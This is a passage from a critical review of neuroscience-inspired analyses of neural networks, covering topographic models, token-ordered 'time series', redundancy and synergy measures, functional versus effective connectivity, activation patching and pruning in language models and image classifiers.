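As a control, the team trained the same model on the same data without the spatial loss. This model had about as many selective units, with about the same selectivity, but they were scattered over the sheet instead of forming large patches as they did with the spatial loss. The spatial loss improved clustering much less for language, multiple demand and theory of mind, perhaps because the team trained the sheet on video and sound but tested these abilities with text.

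Topo-Omni predicted brain activity about as well as the models without the spatial loss in 11 of 12 visual regions, and the difference in the twelfth was tiny. So the layout doesn't improve the predictions or make them much worse.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also used the model to look for unknown regions in the human brain. They grouped two-second video segments, used the groups to define new contrasts, and tested those contrasts on scans of 83 people. Two contrasts, one for animals and one for natural landscapes, produced activity mainly in the right prefrontal cortex. All the animal segments came from one video and all the landscape segments from another, so anything else distinctive about those two videos, such as their pace or mood, could have produced the result. The team says the finding needs to be tested with new stimuli and new participants.

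### Do the clusters explain brain maps?

Topographic models produce patches like those in the brain, but their training objective favours patches. This can still be called an explanation because the objective is very general. It only rewards nearby units for responding alike, with no terms for faces, scenes or verbs. Rathi and colleagues found strong clustering for concrete nouns and verbs (Moran's *I* of 0.80) and much weaker clustering for abstract ones (0.23), which matches an earlier brain study, although the objective has no term for concreteness. The same objective also works for vision, sound and language, and it has a plausible biological basis, since placing similar neurons together should shorten the wiring between them.

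One objection is that Moran's *I* measures nearly the same thing as the spatial loss, so a model trained to make neighbouring units alike will score well on it. Once the model has units that respond to faces, the loss will tend to group them in patches, whatever the reason for patches in the brain. Topo-Omni's control experiment fits this account, since the selectivity was already there and the spatial loss only changed the layout.

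Changing the layout may not require changing what the model computes. If two residual-stream coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then placing $y_1=x_1$ and $y_2=x_1+\tfrac12x_2$ side by side on the sheet gives neighbours that correlate at 0.89. The inverse matrix recovers $x_1$ and $x_2$ exactly, so later layers receive the same numbers. Topo-Omni's trainable matrices could lower the spatial loss this way while the rest of the model stayed the same. A brain can't replace its neurons' responses with such mixtures without rewiring.

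A spatial loss can produce smooth maps, but smoothness alone evidently doesn't make a map brain-like. Topo-Omni has smooth maps of position in the visual field, but they lack the pinwheels of real visual cortex. Its neighbouring audio units respond most strongly to similar pitches, but they lack the overall progression from low to high found in human auditory cortex. *Topoformer* (2025) describes a language model that uses local connections instead of a spatial loss. When Rathi and colleagues tested it, its noun–verb map was highly clustered, but few or none of its units responded significantly differently to nouns and verbs.

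Models that penalize wiring provide somewhat stronger evidence, because the penalty applies to the connections and any similarity between neighbours is a by-product. Some of their structure still follows rather directly from the constraint. Sheeran (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, reports that the connections in such networks are easy to interpret if one knows the spatial constraints.

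A better test is whether the brain's real layout matters, beyond smoothness in general. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* reports such a test in recurrent networks that learned a cognitive task. Only the spatially embedded networks predicted people's fMRI activity, and they needed the true arrangement of brain regions, because smoothness alone was not enough. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) takes a similar approach at a finer scale, using measured positions and wiring from a piece of cortex.

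The smoothness objective is a reasonable explanation of why the cortex has patches, if wiring cost is what makes neighbouring neurons alike. It doesn't explain well which patches exist or where they are. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that development, the statistics of the input and existing connections probably also shape the cortex, and that Topo-Omni can't separate their roles. A stronger test would compare several training objectives on facts that none of them guarantees, such as which regions border each other.

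## What changes because units have no time course of their own?

A voxel's signal rises and falls over many seconds, whether or not the person is shown a stimulus. A unit in a language model has a value only for a particular input, and that value doesn't fade or oscillate after it is calculated. Researchers can still put the values in order and treat them as a time series, but several of the calculations borrowed from brain research ignore the order, and the others measure something different from what they measure in a brain.

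### Three orders that get called time

A model's layers form one kind of order, because each layer can't start until the previous one has finished. A residual-stream coordinate therefore has a series of values across layers, but in the smallest GPT-2 that series has only about a dozen entries, too few for most time-series methods. An MLP neuron has no such series because it exists in only one layer.

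The order of the tokens in a text is the more common choice. In most chat models, a token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so the order reflects a real dependence, but it only loosely matches the order of events in the computer. When a model processes a prompt, the computer handles all the tokens together, one layer at a time, so it finishes layer 1 for the last token before it reaches layer 12 for the first. When the model generates text, it has to choose each token before it can process it. The same text gives the same activations either way, apart from rounding.

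The third order is the sequence of training. Developers often save copies of a model at intervals during training, and a researcher can give each copy the same text and compare the activations. This is more like studying child development than recording from a brain for ten minutes.

None of these orders has a physical duration. A token might take a hundredth of a second on one machine and a full second on another, and produce identical activations. There is no slow blood-flow response to correct for, and no frequency in cycles per second.

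### Shuffling the rows

The renumbering test reorders the columns of the data table. Reordering the rows instead shows whether a calculation uses time. Suppose unit B copies unit A with a delay of one token, as could happen if an attention head carried information from the previous token. The table shows both units over eight tokens, in the original order and then with the odd-numbered tokens moved to the front.

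| | Original order | Odd-numbered tokens first |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Unit B | −1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1 | −1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Correlation at the same token | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation of A with B one token later | 1 | −0.17 |

The ordinary Pearson correlation does not detect the relation between the two units in either version. The lagged correlation detects it before the shuffle but not after it.

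Reordering the tokens doesn't change the Pearson correlation between two units, because the correlation is computed from sums over tokens. It doesn't change the networks that ICA finds either. If *P* reorders the tokens, *X* = *AS* becomes *XP* = *A*(*SP*), which reorders each source's values but leaves the networks in *A* the same.

| Calculation | Does shuffling the rows change the result? |
|---|---|
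| Pearson correlation | No |
| ICA networks | No |
| Localizer t-value | No, if each row keeps its label |
| Lagged correlation, Granger causal modelling | Yes |
| Power spectrum (how much a signal varies at each frequency) | Yes |
| Sliding-window correlation (a separate correlation for each stretch of the recording) | Yes |

Most of the results described so far come from calculations in the first three rows. Liu and colleagues, for example, likened the activations through a text to an fMRI time series, but their ICA would have found the same networks if the tokens' activations had been put in a random order before the analysis. The same is true of ICA and Pearson correlation in brain imaging. Order matters there mainly for judging significance, because neighbouring images resemble each other and so provide less evidence than the same number of independent images.

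The formula for a Pearson correlation ignores the order of the table's rows, but the correlation can still depend on the order of the words. If we scramble the words before the model reads them, attention brings different information into each token, and the correlations may well change.

### Rhythms measured in tokens

In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) use methods that do depend on order. They had GPT-2-medium write passages of 256 tokens. At each token they recorded 128 residual-stream coordinates, 32 from each of four of the model's 24 layers, and processed them much like EEG, the electrical activity recorded from a person's scalp.

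Their first measure, detrended fluctuation analysis, is about persistence. It turns each series into a running total, cuts the total into windows of *s* tokens, removes the straight-line trend from each window, and checks how fast the leftover variation *F* grows with the length of the window:

$$F(s)\propto s^{H}$$

An *H* of 0.5 means that deviations don't persist, and waking brains typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. The second measure filters each series to keep only waves about 7 to 20 tokens long and tracks how closely the 128 coordinates move in step. A recording scores high if this synchrony varies a lot. The two measures together make up an index.

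The index was higher when the team asked the model for a proof, a plan or an explanation than when they asked it to repeat a word. It was also lower when they made the sampling very random, removed most of the attention heads from the last four layers, or added noise to those layers' weights.

The comparison with a damaged brain fails, however, because the recordings come from layers in the first half of the model and the damage was in the last four. Later layers can affect earlier ones only by changing which tokens the model writes. The recorded layers had the same weights in all five conditions, so every difference in the index must come from a difference in the text. The intact model would produce the same recordings if given the damaged model's text.

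The index also scores persistence by its closeness to an *H* of 0.7, which Ugail and Howard took from waking EEG because they lacked a value suited to transformers. In windows as short as theirs, 4 to 32 tokens, purely random numbers score closer to 0.6 than to the usual 0.5. Shuffling the rows of each recording and recalculating would give a proper baseline.

Ugail and Howard acknowledge that tokens have no physiological sampling rate, and they recommend trying other wavelength ranges. A wave of 7 to 20 tokens is about as long as a clause or a short sentence, so punctuation alone might produce some of the rhythm.

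### Predicting performance from correlations

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, use correlations to estimate how well a model predicts a given text. They took about 10,000 texts of 256 to 1,024 tokens for each model family. For each text, they recorded one layer's residual-stream coordinates at every token and correlated every pair of coordinates across the tokens. They trained a simple probe to predict the model's perplexity on the text from this correlation matrix alone, and tested it on texts held out from training. For comparison, they also trained probes on the activations themselves.

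The table gives R², the share of the variation in perplexity that the predictions explain.

| Model | Activations, linear probe | Activations, small network | Correlations, linear probe | Correlations, small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The result also held in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Removing the weakest 90% of the correlations barely affected it, and with only 1% left, R² was still above 0.6. The advantage of correlations over activations was smaller for other targets. On texts about places, the best probes of GPT-2 explained 65% of the variation in latitude and longitude from correlations and 57% from activations.

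Zheng and colleagues calculate these correlations, which they call temporal, with the ordinary Pearson formula, so shuffling the rows would leave every prediction unchanged. They also conclude that a model's "topology", meaning its pattern of correlations, contains far richer information about performance than its activations do. This can't be literally true, because the correlations are calculated from the activations and so can't contain anything that the full table of activations lacks.

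Correlations can contain information that a summary of the activations discards. The tests of time and place used the average activation as their baseline. If the perplexity test did too, this matters, as a small example shows. Suppose two coordinates, *x* and *y*, are each +1 or −1 equally often in every text, and the model's error on a token is 1 + *xy*, so a token is harder to predict when they have the same sign. The averages of *x* and *y* are zero in every text, so they can't help predict a text's average error. But that error is 1 plus the average of *xy*, which equals 1 + *r*, where *r* is the correlation between *x* and *y* in that text. The correlation therefore predicts the average error perfectly, although a probe that saw *x* and *y* at each token could do just as well.

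More generally, if the error depends on products of activations through some matrix *M*, its average over *T* tokens is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} h_t^\top M h_t=\bar h^\top M\,\bar h+\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}\,C_{ij}$$

where $h_t$ holds the activations at token *t*, $\bar h$ is their average and *C* is their covariance matrix. The average activation supplies the first term but not the second. A correlation matrix supplies most of what the second term needs, although it leaves out how much each coordinate varies. The gain from 0.4 to 0.9 could therefore come from ordinary second-order statistics, without any role for the shape of a graph.

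The difference in the number of inputs may also matter. A GPT-2 layer has 768 coordinates, which make 294,528 pairs, so the probe on correlations had far more inputs. Testing on new texts rules out simple memorising, but it doesn't remove this difference.

The probes' input also identifies which two coordinates each correlation belongs to. A probe could therefore predict high perplexity from the correlation between, say, coordinates 12 and 340, which has nothing to do with hubs or modules. To test topology in the stricter sense, a researcher could give the probe only properties that stay the same when the coordinates are renumbered, such as the degree distribution and the clustering. To test the simpler explanation, the researcher could train a probe to predict the error at each token from that token's activations, then average its predictions over the text.

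### Hubs that never change

Zheng and colleagues also looked for a stable core. They averaged the correlation matrices of two small Qwen2.5 models over all the texts in their collection and picked the 50 coordinates with the highest degree. Nearly 40 of these were hubs in every text. Zheng and colleagues call this a default network.

To test whether the hubs matter, they set 1% of the coordinates in a middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models to zero for every token, then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Zeroing random coordinates lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and zeroing the ones with the highest activation lowered it by at least 20%. Zeroing the hubs lowered it by 45.4% in the smallest model and 69.8% in the largest.

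The hubs clearly matter, but the size of the drop is weak evidence of what they do. The percentages are probably relative to each model's original score. If so, a model that falls from 80% to guessing loses 69% of its score, and one that falls from 46% to guessing loses 46%. The damaged models may simply have stopped working, and the larger ones may have lost more only because they started with higher scores.

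Massive activations could explain part of this, since they would make the same few coordinates hubs in every text. But removing the most active coordinates did less damage than removing the hubs, so massive activations probably don't explain all of it, unless the ranking by activation missed coordinates with large negative values. Recalculating the hubs without the first token would be a quick check.

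The name is also misleading, because it suggests the brain's default mode network, which is associated with rest. The hubs in Qwen2.5 are coordinates that stay highly correlated whatever text the model processes, and the team never recorded the model without a text.

### Redundancy and synergy

A correlation shows that two units share information, but not whether they carry more together than they do separately. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the amount by which knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the information gained from learning the result of a fair coin toss.

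Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe how to divide the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\mathrm{Red}+\mathrm{Un}_1+\mathrm{Un}_2+\mathrm{Syn}$$

Redundancy is information that either source provides alone, unique information comes from only one of them, and synergy is available only from both together. The first source's information, $I(X_1;Y)$, is Red + Un₁, the second's, $I(X_2;Y)$, is Red + Un₂, and their joint information, $I(X_1,X_2;Y)$, is Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn. These three equations have four unknowns, so researchers need another rule to solve them. A common one sets the redundancy to the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$.

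The standard example of synergy is exclusive-or. If we toss two fair coins and let *Y* be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match, the result of either coin alone gives no information about *Y*, but the two results together determine it.

| Target *Y* | Bits from $X_1$ | Bits from $X_2$ | Bits from both | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources are copies of *Y* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
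| Exclusive-or of two coins | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The list of both coins' results | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows a weakness of the rule. Each coin gives information only about its own result, so all the information should be unique. The rule instead gives one bit of redundancy and one of synergy, because it compares only the amounts of information and not their content. Riedl and Rosas warn that the rule may be unsuitable for variables that don't follow a bell curve, and that the alternatives rest on requirements that partly contradict each other.

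### A synergistic core in the middle layers

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied this approach to attention heads. They gave models prompts in six categories, from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue, and had them write 100 tokens in reply. At each token they recorded one number per head, the length of its output vector.

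For each pair of heads, they then analysed how much the current two values reveal about the next two:

$$I(X^1_t,X^2_t;\;X^1_{t+1},X^2_{t+1})$$

Their method, integrated information decomposition, splits this quantity into 16 parts according to how the information is shared at one token and at the next. They kept two parts, the synergy that remains synergy at the next token and the redundancy that remains redundancy. They averaged these over all of each head's pairs and ranked the heads from most redundant to most synergistic. The method depends on the order of the rows, so shuffling them would destroy most of what it measures. They note that time in a transformer can be interpreted in several ways, and they chose to treat each token the model writes as a time step.

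Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, and those in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. This held for Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. It also held for the "experts" in DeepSeek V2 Lite, which are alternative feedforward blocks that each handle only some of the tokens. The human brain has a similar gradient, with redundancy highest in sensory and motor areas and synergy highest in areas such as the default mode network.

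The pattern seems to come from training. In saved copies of Pythia-1B, it was absent at the earliest training steps and emerged gradually. An untrained network is the right kind of control for this claim, but the evidence that the pattern emerges during training comes from one model.

The team also switched off heads one after another, and starting with the most synergistic changed the models' predictions more than going in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads lowered scores on the MATH benchmark more than adding it to random or redundant heads. Since the synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, a fairer control would use random heads from those layers. Otherwise, the result may only show that the middle layers matter for mathematics.

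In a final experiment, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues trained only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the synergistic half gave better results than training a random half (a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations) or the redundant half (about 5). With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. They suggest that reinforcement learning promotes generalisation and supervised training promotes memorising. But the experiment used one model and only five runs per group, and the two kinds of training used different data.

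### What the synergy score rewards

The weakness in the coin example matters here because the target is always a list of both heads' next values. Suppose two heads are independent and each repeats its last value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Working through all 16 parts with the minimum rule still gives two bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy, with negative values elsewhere in the decomposition balancing the total. According to Riedl and Rosas, the study used this rule.

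A head could therefore score as synergistic because its output changes slowly and independently of the other heads. Heads in the early and late layers might score as redundant because they all follow the same simple features of the text. This difference between layers would still be learned, and perhaps important, but it would not show that the middle heads combine information.

One could test this by pairing a head's values from one reply with another head's values from a reply to a different prompt. Two such series can't interact, so any synergy between them would come from the measure. If the middle layers still showed the most synergy, the case for a synergistic core would be much weaker.

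The analysis also covers only pairs. If an outcome depends on whether an odd number of three coins land heads, knowing any two of them doesn't help predict it, so a search through pairs would miss the synergy. The analysis uses the length of each attention head's output and ignores its direction, which Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. A head could write entirely different information at two tokens with outputs of the same length.

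Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) report a very similar pattern in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. Their paper appears to rest on its own experiments, including an analysis of Qwen3-8B-Base on school mathematics problems and ablations in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, which makes it a partial replication. But the team used the same head lengths and the same two parts of the decomposition, so any bias in the measure would affect both studies. The pattern was also more gradual when they analysed the feedforward blocks alone, with synergy rising towards the later middle layers.

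Another of their experiments, which uses neither time nor synergy, supports the idea that the middle layers are abstract. They built sequences that follow the same rule in different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", and trained a probe to detect the rule in sequences from one vocabulary. The probe transferred best to the other vocabulary in the middle layers, where the words themselves were harder to recover.

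Synergy can also be measured from the effects of removing components rather than from statistics. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) does this by ablating combinations of ten GPT-2 heads in a task where the model has to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The strongest synergy was between heads that continue repeated patterns and heads that suppress the repeated name. Some heads that hardly mattered on their own contributed noticeably in pairs. Comparing these scores with the token-by-token scores for the same heads would show whether the two methods give similar results.

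The evidence on redundancy in early layers is a little broader. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) reports redundant rather than synergistic groups of three attention heads in the first layers of GPT-2 and BERT, but this is not evidence about the middle layers.

### Does a model have a resting state?

The brain is always active. Gros (2009), in *Cognitive computation with autonomously active neural networks*, notes that it spends most of its energy on internal processes, and that the response to an identical stimulus can vary from trial to trial by as much as the response itself. He describes two views of this internal activity. It may be a largely random background that helps with other tasks, or the core of cognition, which the senses modulate but don't drive.

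A feedforward network has no equivalent of the brain's resting activity, because its activations don't change between inputs. The same is true of a chatbot between a user's messages. Showing an image classifier a blank image a thousand times would produce a thousand identical rows of activations, so there would be no variation to correlate.

Even when averaged over thousands of web pages, a model's correlation matrix still describes its response to typical web pages. Similarly, averaging scans of a person watching a thousand films wouldn't show what their brain does when they lie in the dark.

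Free-running generation, in which a language model starts with only the marker that opens a text and continues from there, comes closer to a resting-state scan. But the only randomness is in the choice of tokens, so the correlations are still signal correlations, and feeding in the finished text would reproduce them. Free-running text could show which patterns a model falls into when nobody sets the topic. Comparing it with human text of the same length would be a reasonable experiment, but the result would not be equivalent to a resting-state scan.

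Recurrent networks are a better place to look for activity without input, because their units feed back into one another and can sustain it, though many don't. Gros describes reservoir networks, which are randomly connected and usually fall quiet some time after the input stops, although feedback from their output can keep them active. An attractor network settles into one stable pattern and stays there, so again there are no fluctuations to correlate.

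In other designs, activity keeps changing even without input. In one that Gros discusses, each neuron has a reserve that runs down while the neuron is active and refills while it is inactive. A pattern of activity lasts until the reserves of its neurons run low, and then another group of neurons takes over. Neurons in the same group therefore become active and inactive together, and the length of each phase depends on how quickly the reserves change, so these units do have a time course of their own. A researcher could record such a network without input, find its groups, and check whether the same groups respond together to stimuli, as Smith and colleagues did for the human brain in 2009.

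## If all the weights are known, what does functional connectivity add?

Neuroscientists rely on correlations largely because they can't easily measure wiring or causes in a living person. Researchers studying a language model can read every weight, repeat every run exactly and change any unit, so they don't need correlations to find out what is connected or what causes what. But the weights alone don't show which units work together on real inputs, and testing every combination of units would take too many runs. Correlations can suggest which combinations to test, although the practical gains so far are modest, particularly in language models.

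### What the weights leave open

Most pairs of neurons in a brain have no direct connection, so a wiring diagram rules out a lot. In a transformer, it rules out very little. Each MLP neuron writes to the residual stream through its outgoing weights, and every MLP neuron in a later layer reads from the stream through its incoming weights. Leaving normalisation aside, the direct connection from neuron *i* to a later neuron *j* has the strength

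$$c_{ij}=w_j^{\text{in}}\cdot w_i^{\text{out}}$$

which is almost never exactly zero. The smallest GPT-2 has about 620 million such connections between its MLP neurons, without counting the routes that pass through attention heads or other neurons.

The connections between tokens vary with the text, because an attention head uses the text to calculate how much information to move from each earlier token. The weights contain only the rule for that calculation.

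Nonlinear functions have a similar effect. Suppose unit B outputs max(0, 5A − 10C), where A and C are either 0 or 1. The weight from A to B is large, but if C is active whenever A is on news articles, B never responds to A on those inputs, while if C is inactive on computer code, B follows A perfectly. The researcher has to run the model on real inputs to find this out, which is a reason to record activations, though not necessarily to correlate them.

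He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue that interpretability research should borrow from neuroscience, and they cite the worm *C. elegans* as a warning. Researchers mapped all its neurons and their connections, but the map wasn't enough to explain how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour. The comparison somewhat understates what we know about a model, because the worm's map doesn't give the strength of each connection the way a weight does.

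Weights can reveal more if researchers follow them over several steps. Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026), in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, trained small recurrent networks with 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 16 outputs. The inputs came in four groups, and the networks had to average each group over five time steps, or add, subtract or multiply the averages. The team put all the weights into one matrix *W*. The entries of $W^k$ add up the contributions of every route of *k* steps between two units, so the sum

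$$R=\sum_{k=2}^{L+1}(\alpha W^*)^k$$

covers all the routes that fit into a sequence of *L* time steps. Here *W*\* is a rescaled version of *W*, and α, set to 0.8, makes longer routes count for less. The team then compared the input-to-output part of *R* with the ideal solution to each task.

| Task | Correlation of the hidden weights with the ideal solution | Correlation of the multi-step routes with the ideal solution |
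|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Subtraction | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Addition | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Multiplication | 0.03 | 0.92 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that raw weights don't reveal what a network has learned but multi-step routes do. The low correlations in the middle column are weak evidence for the claim about raw weights, because renumbering the hidden units would change them without changing the network. The right-hand column doesn't have this problem, because inputs and outputs have fixed roles.

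The success of the multi-step routes counts against functional connectivity, because the team recovered the structure without recording any activations. But the multiplication result is weaker evidence. The ideal solution there is the average change in each output when an input changes. For an output such as $\mu_1\mu_2$, the effect of changing $\mu_1$ is $\mu_2$, which averages to zero over the inputs. Only the first output, which equals $\mu_1$, remains in the ideal solution. The routes can therefore match that solution closely without showing that the network multiplies anything, which would require looking at particular inputs.

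### The common-input error

The main risk in inferring connections from correlations is common input. Two unconnected brain regions can correlate because both receive fibres from a third. Similarly, suppose unit C feeds units A and B, and each also receives an independent input as strong as the one from C. A and B then correlate at 0.5, even though neither feeds the other.

The usual remedy is partial correlation, which removes whatever C can linearly predict. This works perfectly if A and B respond in proportion to C. But suppose they respond to C², so that −2 and 2 have the same effect, and C is equally likely to be positive or negative.

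| How A and B respond | A with B | A with C | B with C | A with B after controlling for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To C | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| To C² | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the second row, C doesn't correlate with A or B, so controlling for it changes nothing. The analysis indicates a direct link between A and B that doesn't exist, even though the researcher recorded all three units without noise.

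Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, found a broader version of this problem. Even with unlimited data from every cell in a circuit, sophisticated methods tended to infer connections between neurons that were highly correlated but unconnected. The errors arose when the statistical model didn't match how the network worked. The linear correction in the second row of the table has the same mismatch.

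In an artificial network, a researcher can test whether unit A affects unit B in a single experiment, by changing only A. B may not change even if the two are correlated, so correlation is a poor way to reconstruct wiring that is already known.

The same error can affect arguments about what survives damage. Illeperuma and colleagues cite people whose main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain has been cut, usually to treat epilepsy. These people still show functional connectivity, which the team takes as a sign that function can outlast some of its structure. That may well be true, but the two halves could also stay correlated because both receive the same sights and sounds, or signals from deeper parts of the brain.

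### Switching off parts of a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscientists' methods on a system that people already understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip found in early home computers and games consoles. They treated three video games as the chip's "behaviours". In one experiment, they simulated removing one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

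Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all the games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. The transistors perform simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and only one game happened to need a particular operation. Jonas and Kording therefore call it grossly misleading to conclude that the chip might have a "Donkey Kong transistor".

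This is a problem for interventions as well as correlations. The experiment correctly identified which transistors a game needed, but it didn't reveal what they did. The same could be true of the neurons that Han and colleagues found to matter mainly for one domain of tasks. A neuron might be necessary for arithmetic but not for social reasoning because it performs some general operation that the social tasks don't require. Testing more tasks per domain makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

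The analogy has limits. Engineers designed each transistor in the chip to act as a switch, whereas training may well give a neuron a role that is easier to name. The test was also crude, since it recorded only whether a game started. More detail about what went wrong might have been more informative.

### Effective connectivity with and without intervention

The methods that neuroscientists use to infer influence from recordings differ considerably from what researchers do in a model. Granger causal modelling measures how much the past of one signal, *x*, improves a prediction of another, *y*, that already uses *y*'s own past:

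$$F_{x\to y}=\ln\frac{\text{error variance using the past of }y}{\text{error variance using the past of }y\text{ and }x}$$

If *F* is clearly above zero, *x* is said to "Granger-cause" *y*, even if *x* has no influence on *y*. In a language model, for example, unit A might respond to an opening quotation mark and unit B to the word after it. A's past will then predict B even if B gets its information from the text without using A.

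Dynamic causal modelling starts from a proposed wiring scheme. In its common form, the hidden neural activity *z* of the regions changes according to

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=\Big(K+\sum_j u_jM_j\Big)z+Du$$

where *u* describes the stimuli and tasks, *K* contains the influence of each region on the others, $M_j$ contains the changes that condition *j* makes to those influences, and *D* determines which regions the stimuli drive directly. The researcher fits this to the scan together with a model of the blood response, repeats the process for other wiring schemes, and prefers the one that fits best after a penalty for complexity. If every proposed scheme omits an important region, the winner will be wrong too.

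Activation patching can measure A's effect on any later unit B, as well as on the model's answer. The researcher runs the model on a prompt, runs it again with A's activation replaced by its value from a matched prompt, and compares B in the two runs. Attribution patching estimates the effect of this swap, while activation patching measures it directly. Activation patching requires neither a prediction from the past nor a proposed scheme.

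The difference is A's total effect on B for this pair of prompts. To find the direct effect, the researcher repeats the run with the replaced activation while holding all the units between A and B at their original values. The total and direct effects can differ a lot. If A raises B by 1 directly but lowers it by 1 through another unit, its total effect is zero.

| | Granger causal modelling | Dynamic causal modelling | Activation patching |
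|---|---|---|---|
| What the researcher changes | Nothing | The stimulus or task | One unit's activation |
| Evidence for an influence | Better prediction from another signal's past | A better fit for a scheme that includes the influence | A difference between two runs |
| Main way to go wrong | An unrecorded common cause | No realistic scheme among the candidates | Unsuitable prompts or replacement values |

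Patching is far more reliable for a given pair of prompts, because the runs have no noise and the researcher controls the change. But the result can depend heavily on the replacement values. Han and colleagues, for example, saw much smaller effects when they set neurons to zero than when they used values from the alternative problem. Zero may also be a value that the unit never takes on real text. The experiment then shows how the model behaves in an unfamiliar state, whereas correlations describe its ordinary behaviour.

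### When another component takes over

An ablation can underestimate a component's importance if another one compensates. Suppose attention head H adds 2 points to the score of the correct answer. Head K reads H's output and adds nothing when H is present, but adds 1.5 points when H is removed. Ablating H then lowers the score by only 0.5 points.

| Heads switched off | Score of the correct answer |
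|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| H | 1.5 |
| K | 2.0 |
| H and K | 0 |

Switching off H alone suggests that H contributes half a point, and switching off K alone suggests that K contributes nothing. Only the last row shows that the answer depends entirely on H and K.

This does happen in real models. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer in language models, another layer compensated. The models had been trained without dropout, so the compensation wasn't just a result of training with missing units.

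Compensation differs from redundancy, where two mechanisms run at the same time and either is enough, as with two units that both copy the input. The two copies correlate perfectly, so a researcher who measures correlations knows to switch them off together. Ablating every pair of MLP neurons in the smallest GPT-2 would take about 680 million runs for each text, while one ordinary run per text provides the activations for all the correlations.

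The best case for functional connectivity in models is probably that correlations can produce a shortlist for interventions to test. Deng, Angstadt and colleagues worked this way when they grouped sparse features by co-activation and then switched the groups off. But the shortlist will miss some components, such as Head K, which is inactive on every normal input and so has no defined correlation with anything.

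### Pruning by functional connectivity

If functional connectivity identifies the units that matter, it should help to decide which ones a network can lose. Illeperuma and colleagues tried this with image classifiers, using the output layer's similarity matrices for correctly and incorrectly classified images of each class. They reduced each matrix to a single axis, on which units with similar connections have similar values, and subtracted the incorrect version from the correct one. They then extracted the main directions $u_k$ in which these differences vary across the classes. Each earlier unit *i* gets a score based on

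$$s_{i,k}=\langle w_i,\;u_k\odot\bar w\rangle$$

where $w_i$ holds the unit's weights, $\bar w$ is the average weight vector of the output layer, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The team removed the units with the lowest scores and retrained only the output layer.

The method uses less functional connectivity than its description suggests. It measures the similarities only in the output layer, which has ten units if there are ten classes of image. It scores earlier units using their weights, not their activity. For most layers, the printed formula multiplies vectors of different lengths, so it must leave out a step. The paper's proof that the score favours relevant units doesn't help much, because it defines a relevant unit as one that scores higher by some margin.

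The results are still fairly good. The table compares the method with whichever of three others lost the least accuracy when each removed 70% of a network's parameters.

| Network and images | Accuracy lost, functional connectivity | Accuracy lost, best other method | Computation saved, functional connectivity | Computation saved, other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2Net, CIFAR-10 | 7.7 points | 5.1 points | 57.0% | 90.5% |
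| Conv6Net, CIFAR-10 | 0 points | 6.2 points | 36.0% | 17.2% |
| Conv2Net, CIFAR-100 | 3.6 points | 15.6 points | 33.2% | 87.8% |
| Conv6Net, CIFAR-100 | 18.6 points | 38.0 points | 48.2% | 89.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 20.5 points | 47.3 points | 93.7% | 90.8% |

In the third and fourth rows, the new method lost less accuracy but also saved much less computation, so those comparisons are uneven. The second and fifth rows are better evidence, because there it lost less accuracy and saved more computation. But the team chose its best versions from a search over many combinations of thresholds, and all the methods had to leave the pruned layers as they were, which may handicap methods designed for a network that is retrained in full afterwards. A loss of 20 points would also be too much for most uses.

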